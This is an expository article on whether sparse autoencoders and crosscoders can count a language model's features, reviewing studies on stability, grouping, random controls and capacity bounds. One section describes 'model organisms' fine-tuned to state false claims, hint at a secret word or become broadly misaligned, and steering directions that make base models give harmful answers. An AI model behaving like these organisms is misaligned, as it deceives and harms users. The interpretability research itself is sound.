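Many of the BatchTopK latents have clear meanings. Some respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. Artificially activating the latent for harmful requests made the model at first decline to explain how to make cheese. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK latents are active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is.

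There is good reason to think these latents are specific to the chat model, but the concepts they represent may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that is now active on different inputs. A latent for harmful requests, for example, could represent either kind of concept.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

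BatchTopK crosscoders can miss changes when fine-tuning teaches a model something very specific. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that such changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss, so common shared features take nearly all the available places. This bias is the opposite of false proliferation, because it leaves small but real additions uncounted.

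Their method reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the two models. It adds a loss term that these latents can reduce only by predicting the difference between the models' activations. Some of the training data comes from the two models' own responses to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten "model organisms", models deliberately fine-tuned to show a known behaviour. One stated false claims about baking cakes, another gave hints about a secret word, and several had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. For each model, they took the three latents whose directions differed most in length and checked whether adding or subtracting those directions changed the behaviour. They found at least one relevant latent in all ten models, compared with only four or five using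 ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

They call the other methods' failures "false positives", but these are misses, because the method found no relevant latent. The percentages cannot be compared with the false-label rates that Minder and colleagues reported.

In a control experiment, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would report differences that don't exist. The relative length of the directions, where 0.5 means equal length, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the latents that were allowed to differ. This is good evidence that the method does not produce large differences when the models are identical. The experiment does not test for enlargement, because identical models also have features of identical strength. Testing for enlargement would require strengthening a known feature in one copy and seeing whether the method reports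 it as new.

Some of their other results suggest that fine-tuning may often strengthen what the base model already contains. In the cake example, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the direction they had found to its activations. Directions from the misaligned models likewise made their base models give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment direction as a capability that the base model already has but does not normally use.

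If that is right, even a latent that reliably controls the new behaviour may correspond to an old feature made stronger. But the experiment does not show that the base model activates this direction on its own. The base model's later layers are very similar to those of the fine-tuned model, so they might respond to the direction in the same way even if the model only began to use it during fine-tuning. The model that had acquired a preference for cats fits the old-feature interpretation less well. On unrelated prompts, adding that model's direction to the base model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but no clear preference for cats.

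## What a feature count independent of size would require

The disector gives the right number of cells on average because cells are separate objects, every cell has exactly one top, and the observer knows what fraction of the tissue the sections cover. A feature count independent of size would likewise need a discrete unit, a rule that counts each unit once, and a known sampling design.

### What full access to a network solves

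The best objection to the comparison with tissue is that stereology solves a sampling problem interpretability researchers don't have. A pathologist has to cut tissue to see inside it, but researchers can record every neuron in a network, run the same input again, and change one activation at a time. Researchers who look at only a plot or a hundred neurons do so by choice.

The objection is right about sampled neurons, because the bias disappears when a researcher examines all of them. It is weaker for inputs, because even with full access to the model, a researcher can run only a tiny share of all possible texts through it. A feature active on one token in a billion has only a 39 percent chance of appearing in 500 million tokens, the amount Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. For a feature ten times as frequent, the chance is 99 percent. Frequency is one of the four senses of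 size, so even a perfect list of the features in a body of text would favour large ones.

Even if we read every activation, we would also have to decide what to count. Nyengaard and Marcussen reconstructed two glomeruli completely, but they could count the capillaries only because they had defined capillaries by loops, and the number of loops doesn't change when vessels stretch.

Activation vectors come with no such definition. If they formed a round Gaussian cloud, every set of perpendicular axes would describe them equally well, and no amount of data could single one out. Sparse features can make one set identifiable, but only under assumptions about how the features are distributed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not a model represents it. There are infinitely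 many such functions, so even a researcher with complete access to the network needs a criterion for which of them count as its features.

### Are latents the unit?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAE latents could be the basic units of a network. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Counting requires all three properties. If the set is not unique, two researchers can get different totals from the same network. If it is incomplete, the total is too low, and if its units are not atomic, the total depends on how finely one divides them.

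They tested completeness with the transplants described earlier. Adding some latents from a wider dictionary improved a narrower one's reconstructions. Adding others made the reconstructions worse, because the narrower dictionary already represented the same information, which was then added twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

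The narrower dictionary was therefore incomplete, but the figure of 657 is not a count of missing features, because the cosine similarities vary continuously and the figure depends on a cut-off of 0.7. Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B.

One test of atomicity used a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 latent directions. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five in 73 percent of 1,000 cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

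The sparsity penalty can produce such compound latents. Suppose a network has separate features for 5 languages and 8 topics, and every text activates one of each. A dictionary with 13 latents would need two active latents per text. A dictionary with 40 latents, one for each combination, would need only one, so it would have a lower penalty. A researcher who counted the larger dictionary's latents would report 40 features instead of 13. Unlike tiling, which adds latents for a single feature, this adds latents by combining separate features.

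The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the latent directions. Some of the rest may be specific to individual latents, in which case those latents are not merely combinations of meta-latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE rebuilds only the directions, and that the experiment did not test whether the components match anything in the model's activations or behaviour. The researchers also chose the number of meta-latents, so counting meta-latents instead of latents would raise the same problem. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

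### Do the same latents come back in another training run?

Uniqueness is easier to test. Researchers can train the same SAE several times from different random starting points, or seeds, and compare their latents. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds, 94 percent of the latents in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

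Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found less agreement in a much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and used the same cut-off to calculate how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 percent. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. At this rate, a second run would add about 4,100 distinct latents to the 16,384 from the first, even though the network had not changed.

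One remedy would be to count only the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these are more useful, since removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. They removed more unstable latents because those are less active. But stable latents were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones, and more of them had very high activations. A count of stable latents would therefore favour frequent and strong features, so it would again depend on size.

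The directions of the unstable latents lie mostly in a part of activation space that is similar from run to run, so these latents are not simply noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide the same region differently. In a synthetic model with known features, SAEs likewise recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

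*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that when several latents tend to be active together, an SAE can often replace their directions with others in the same subspace with little effect on the loss. It therefore predicts that the random initialization and the penalty determine which directions a run finds, but have less effect on which subspace it finds.

The agreement between subspaces is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shared region is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupy about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60 percent of the squared length of any direction.

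*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes exceptions among latents for structural motifs in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for some of these motifs overlapped by only 0.13 between seeds, compared with 0.36 for single amino acids matched in the same way.

Researchers can also build stability into the procedure. According to Shi and colleagues, Brzozowski and Chung traced the reported stability of one type of SAE to a shared starting point, which made the dictionaries identical before training began. With independent starting points, that type of SAE lost its stability advantage.

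Even a perfectly stable subspace does not determine how many features it contains. The same plane could contain two features at right angles, three at 120 degrees, or five, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

### Counting a group of latents once

If many latents can tile one feature, the whole group should count as one item, which requires a way to find the groups. Clustering the activation vectors themselves won't find them, because features add together. If two circular features are active at once, their sums form a torus, which is one connected object rather than two. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries whose entries are points instead of directions. If the points closely cover the combined activations of two manifolds, and the second manifold stays away from the origin, none of the points can lie close to the first manifold alone.

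They therefore group latents instead, according to which ones are active together. For each input, latent i gets the value sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. Suppose latents for "goal" and "referee" are active together only because both accompany a latent for football. Their plain correlation would be high, but their coupling would be close to zero.

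A positive coupling means two latents tend to be active together, as when a few latents jointly span a manifold, while a negative coupling means they exclude each other, as when each covers a different stretch of a curve. Both are evidence of a shared manifold, so Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign and use a standard algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled latents. They then check whether each group's activity has only a few dimensions.

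In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the groups matched the true manifolds well when about 8 to 16 latents were active at once. The groups were hard to distinguish when fewer were active, and single manifolds broke into several groups when more were. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, though nobody had specified these concepts in advance. It also found a group that nobody had described before, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

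Joint activity seems to identify groups better than similar directions do, but the evidence comes from a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Of the five measures compared, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly.

Counting groups would make the total depend much less on extent. A circle would count once, whether 4 or 24 latents represented it. But Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to parts of several manifolds and blur the groups. Shi and colleagues also object that the usual interpretation of the couplings requires every combination of active latents to be possible. A TopK SAE doesn't meet this requirement, because it keeps exactly k latents active, so one can switch on only if another switches off. The SAEs for the artificial data were TopK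 SAEs. The one for Llama fixed only the average number of active latents, so the problem should be milder there.

Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect between rare latents. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in 100,000 would be active together on only one token in 10 billion. A sample of 500 million tokens would probably contain no joint activity whether the latents were independent or mutually exclusive. The method would therefore tend to group the tiles of common features but leave those of rare features separate, which would inflate the count of rare features.

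Joint activity also does not show whether latents that exclude each other belong to one feature or several. Few texts are in both French and German, so latents for the two languages would exclude each other just as two tiles on a curve do. Language could be one feature with many values or a set of separate features, and researchers face the same question with the seven weekdays. A definition could settle the question and make totals comparable among researchers who use it, but the couplings alone do not provide one.

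### Tests on random networks and known features

Any counting method should report few features where there is nothing to find. One way to test this is to keep part of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues did this by holding the directions of some SAEs close to their starting points and, as Shi and colleagues report, by freezing the encoder or decoder of others. On a test of how well descriptions of latents predict their activity, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A researcher who counted every latent with a good description as a feature would therefore probably find almost as many features in a dictionary of nearly random directions as in a trained one.

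Random directions do poorly on some tests. Makelov and colleagues found that, on sentences about who gave something to whom, a frozen decoder gave much worse control over the model's answers than a trained one. A count based on such control would be harder to inflate but would cover only the features relevant to that task.

Another control is to train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues found similar average interpretability scores for trained and random language models in several settings, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues. The difference between trained and random networks was much clearer for chess, where researchers know what the features should be. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, used latents from SAEs trained on a chess network to work out which piece stood on which square. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for the trained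 network and 0.01 for a random one.

Even this test needed a further check. The score was 0.52 at the first layer of the trained network, although other methods found little information about the board in that layer. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so they were easy to guess. When Karvonen and colleagues left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

With artificial data, the true number of features is known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 equally frequent features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Two types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Counting latents would have given the correct total even though these SAEs had found almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent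 of the directions in the same setting, so the failure came from the type of SAE rather than the data alone.

When some features were much more frequent than others, the two types that had failed recovered 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all belonging to the most frequent features. So the count of recovered features depended on frequency, even though the true number of features had stayed the same.

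A single training setting can have a similar effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4 percent with 50, a drop from 126 features to 30. Such results don't provide a correction factor for language models, whose features may be correlated, curved or arranged in hierarchies, but they do provide a minimum test. A method described as independent of size should give the same count when researchers change the strength, frequency or extent of known features and keep their number fixed.

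### How many features could a layer hold?

Mathematicians approach the number of features differently, by asking how many a layer could hold. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and m possible features, at most k of which are active on any input. The largest possible m depends on which methods are allowed for recovering the features from the layer.

If any algorithm can be used to read the features, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by a classical result on sparse signals. But a linear probe, or a neuron in the next layer before its nonlinearity, can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions are then enough to read every feature to a fixed accuracy on every possible input, and that nearly as many, at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k), are necessary. Giving the probe an offset and an activation function does not help much.

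The square of k comes from the worst possible input. The reading for one feature contains a small error from each of the other active features. If all k errors have the same sign, they add up, so each must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. With random directions, the typical overlap between two features is about 1/√d, so d must grow with k². On a typical input, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √k. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that about k log m dimensions are then enough.

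Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the permitted error is 0.5. The largest overlap between any two directions is about 0.12, so the simple worst-case argument guarantees correct readings only when at most 4 features are active. Up to 26 features can be active at once, by Vompa's formula, with at least a 99 percent probability that all million readings are correct. With a billion features, the limit falls only to 19.

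Garg and colleagues also showed that two features can have very similar directions and still be easy to read separately. Each feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the probes for the others, but the probes need not point the same way as the features. This is only a mathematical possibility, but it casts doubt on any count that merges latents because their directions are similar.

A network needs more neurons to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of yes-or-no functions. A fixed-depth network with d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d such functions, roughly because it has only about d² weights to specify them. But the number of such features it could store grows exponentially with d.

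"How many features" can therefore refer to several quantities, none of which is the number of features in a particular trained network. The formulas below omit constant factors.

| Quantity | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Features storable, with any decoder | k log(m/k) dimensions are enough |
| Features linearly readable on every input | k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly as many are necessary |
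| Features linearly readable on typical inputs | k log m dimensions are enough |
| Features computable | At most d²/log d with d neurons, for certain yes-or-no functions |
| Dictionary width | The researcher's choice before training |

Capacity sets an upper limit on the number of features a network can hold, but the actual number may be much lower. A cubic millimetre has room for about 1.4 million round cells 10 micrometres across, but the tissue in the earlier example contained 100,000. The gap could be far larger for networks because their storage capacity grows exponentially with width. The limit therefore rules out few of the counts that anyone is likely to report. It is also the same for trained and untrained networks with the same number of dimensions.
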